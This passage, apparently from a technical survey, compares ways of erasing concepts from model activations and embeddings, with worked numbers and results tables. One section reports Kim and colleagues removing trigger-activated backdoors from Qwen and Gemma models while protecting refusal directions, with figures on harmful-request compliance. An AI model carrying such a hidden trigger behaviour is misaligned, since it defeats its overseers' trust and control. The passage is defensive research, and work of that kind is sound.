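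|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Projecting out b | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0 | 2 |
| Projecting out u | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Kim and colleagues' formula | (2, −1.5) | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |

Projecting out u leaves 1.2 of the unwanted reading, which comes from the protected direction. The other formula cancels this remainder by making the second coordinate negative, which requires a larger change. The factor is 1/|u|, which is 1.25 here and would be 3.2 if b and the protected direction had a cosine of 0.95.

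Neither edit removes everything the unwanted behaviour adds. If the behaviour shifts a hidden state by 5b = (3, 4), the shift becomes (3, 0) after projecting out u and (3, −2.25) under the second formula. Both edits keep the 3 units along the protected direction, as would any edit that leaves protected readings unchanged. A new probe could still detect the behaviour, so these edits don't provide linear guardedness when b overlaps with the protected subspace.

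Kim and colleagues used the formula to remove backdoors, which are behaviours someone has trained into a model to appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. They assume the trigger is known. In the Qwen and Gemma models they studied, the backdoor direction overlapped with refusal, mostly outside the main refusal direction, so they protected four refusal directions. They permanently edited the weights of the middle and later layers, one layer at a time, and fitted a small correction at each layer because the earlier edits had shifted the refusal readings.

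For one backdoor in a Gemma model, removing b without protection increased the model's rate of answering harmful requests by 14.0 percentage points. Protecting one refusal direction reduced this increase to 11.6 points, and the full method, with four directions and the corrections, reduced it to 5.8. Across six backdoors, the rate rose by an average of 4.0 points in Gemma and fell by an average of 3.7 in Qwen, though the Qwen results varied widely.

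Other side effects were small. The models lost under 1% of their benchmark performance on average, and the KL divergence on ordinary prompts was 0.03 to 0.11 per token, compared with 0.38 to 0.73 for four methods based on fine-tuning. The backdoor that made the model refuse ordinary requests survived more than the others, as one would expect, because the part of its shift in the protected subspace stays.

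### Acting only on selected inputs

A gate can avoid side effects on ordinary inputs by leaving them unedited. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, use one to make models stop reproducing particular content. A small separate model embeds each query and compares it with stored clusters of the content to forget. If no cluster has a cosine similarity of at least 0.55 with the query, the model runs unchanged. Otherwise, a hook subtracts a direction for the matching clusters and then restores the hidden state's original length. The researchers remove the component shared with content to keep from this direction beforehand. This is steering, not projection, but a gate could switch a projection on and off in the same way.

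Turani and colleagues tested three Llama models that had learned facts about fictional authors and had to forget 1% or 5% of them. A combined score for retained knowledge and general ability stayed within 0.01 of the unedited model's in all six cases. Applying a single vector to every input instead reduced the score to zero in the smallest model. In a control that kept the gate but replaced the edit with an instruction to refuse, the score was just as good, which shows that the gate was responsible for sparing other content. However, the model in the control still assigned high probability to the answers it was supposed to forget.

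The gate works here because the content to forget has a recognisable topic. Sycophancy can occur on any topic, so a gate for it would have to detect that the user is wrong, which is much harder than recognising a topic. Inputs that the gate selects by mistake get the full side effects of the edit, and those it misses get no correction.

### Full projection as one end of a curve

Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, treat the amount to remove as a trade-off. They split an embedding e of length one into a part inside the unwanted subspace, of length p, and a part outside it, of length q. The best compromises all keep these two directions and change only the balance between them:

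u = α (direction of the inside part) + √(1 − α²) (direction of the outside part)

Here α is how much of the unwanted attribute remains. At α = p, the embedding is unchanged. At α = 0, it is the full orthogonal projection rescaled to length one, the point on the curve with the best fairness and the worst utility. Lian and colleagues measure the loss of utility as one minus the cosine between u and e.

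For p = 0.6 and q = 0.8, full projection lowers the cosine to 0.8, a loss of 0.2. The formula that Lian and colleagues derive gives α = 0.24 and a cosine of 0.92. It sets the remaining attribute and the loss to the same fraction of their maximums, here about 40%. This avoids having to tune a strength, but it is unsuitable when the attribute must be removed completely.

The clearest benefit appeared in image generation with Stable Diffusion. For prompts such as "a photo of a doctor", the plain projection of Chuang and colleagues reduced gender imbalance from 47.9 to 39.6, and the new method reduced it to 39.7. On a set of difficult prompts that specified a gender, the unedited model produced that gender in 75.4% of images. Plain projection lowered this to 53.4% because it also removed the requested gender, while the new method lowered it only to 74.6%.

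In image search, the new method preserved accuracy better than plain projection and reduced gender skew more. On one collection of captioned photographs, the right image was among the first five results for 91.0% of captions before any edit, 84.4% after plain projection and 90.4% with the new method. Gender skew fell from 20.3 to 14.1 with plain projection and to 11.8 with the new method. Stopping partway along the curve can't explain the lower skew. The new method also removes the differences between group descriptions instead of the descriptions themselves, averages several wordings, and edits images as well as text in search. These changes probably matter more. A test of full projection with the same subspace would have separated their effect from that of stopping partway.

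### The cost of removing nonlinear traces

All the edits above deal with linear information. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tried to remove every statistical trace of a concept and recorded what other information was lost along the way. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to reduce a measure of dependence that includes nonlinear relationships, while preserving information about the original vectors and, where labels exist, about a task.

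On BERT embeddings of biographies and tweets, the best earlier methods still let a nonlinear classifier predict gender or race 8 to 14 percentage points better than guessing the majority. Obliviator reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. It kept nearly all the information about a tweet's sentiment when given task labels, but lost a noticeable amount without them. Removing gender from bi

ography embeddings lowered accuracy at predicting professions less for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model than for BERT. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss depends largely on how a model has mixed the two concepts, not only on how they are related in the world. The loss was also larger when the removed concept and the task were more strongly associated in the sample.

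Another explanation for damage is that an edit produces vectors unlike any that occur naturally. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, therefore restrict each step to directions in which similar natural vectors differ from one another:

1. Train a nonlinear probe for the concept, and compute the direction in which its prediction changes fastest at the vector to be edited.
2. Find the vector's nearest neighbours among unedited vectors, and compute the main directions in which those neighbours vary.
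3. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along these, giving more weight to directions with more variation.
4. Subtract some of the vector's component along the result, moving at most a set fraction of the average distance to the neighbours.
5. Repeat, retraining the probe every eight rounds.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes the two directions in which the spread of the two groups differs most. Avitan and colleagues tested three concepts (sycophancy, gender and safety) in 13 language models, for 39 settings. Each concept had a control, such as profession for gender, and they limited how much an edit could reduce accuracy on the control. The table shows the number of settings in which a new nonlinear probe's accuracy was within half a point of that from always guessing the majority class.

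| Method | Limit of 1 point | 3 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Obliviator | 13 | 13 | 13 | 17 |
| MANCE++ | 19 | 32 | 34 | 35 |

Removing nonlinear traces therefore often lowers control accuracy by more than one point but seldom by more than five. The drop was largest for gender, which is strongly associated with profession. Linear methods were already enough for sycophancy on this dataset, which suggests that its examples differed in a simple way.

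A version without the restriction to natural directions did worse, reaching chance in only 7 settings at the strictest limit. But it also used one step size for all vectors instead of a limit for each, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the restriction. The probe that checked the result had only 128 hidden units, and a stronger one might recover more information.

Neither method is ready to run inside a model while it generates text. MANCE took about eight minutes on the gender data, while LEACE took seconds. About half of MANCE's time went into recomputing the main directions of local variation in every round. Most of the rest went into data transfers and arithmetic outside the graphics processor, which better software could speed up. Obliviator can change the number of dimensions in a vector, and the model's next layer couldn't take a vector of a different size as input. Both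 teams measured what new classifiers could recover from the edited vectors, which doesn't show how the model's own fixed layers would respond.

### Guarantees and data

| Edit | What it guarantees | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain projection | Zero component along r in every edited vector | A direction |
| LEACE | Linear guardedness on the fitted data, with the smallest average change | Concept labels and a good estimate of Σ |
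| SPLINCE | Linear guardedness and unchanged covariance with a task | The same, plus task labels |
| Protected subspace | Zero reading along b and unchanged protected readings where the edit acts | Examples of both behaviours |
| Gate | No change to inputs it doesn't select | Examples of the inputs to select |
| Lian and colleagues' compromise | A limit on how far each embedding moves | Written descriptions of the groups |
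| Obliviator | Independence from the concept, if its measure truly reaches zero | Concept labels, preferably task labels |
| MANCE | None, only test results | Concept labels and many natural vectors |

LEACE needs a good estimate of Σ, which takes a lot of data. For hidden states of 5,120 numbers, Σ has about 13 million distinct entries, and *LEACE* used about 4 million tokens to fit its edits to language models. With the 100 or 200 examples typical of behaviour directions, the probe direction Σ⁻¹s can fit noise. LEACE would then seem to remove the concept completely from those examples but could leave much of it in new hidden states.

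A standard remedy is to add a multiple of the identity matrix to Σ before inverting it. The edit still satisfies Ps = 0 for the estimated s, and it approaches orthogonal projection plus a constant as the multiple grows. With little data, orthogonal projection along the difference in means, corrected for the average, may therefore be safer even though it removes more.
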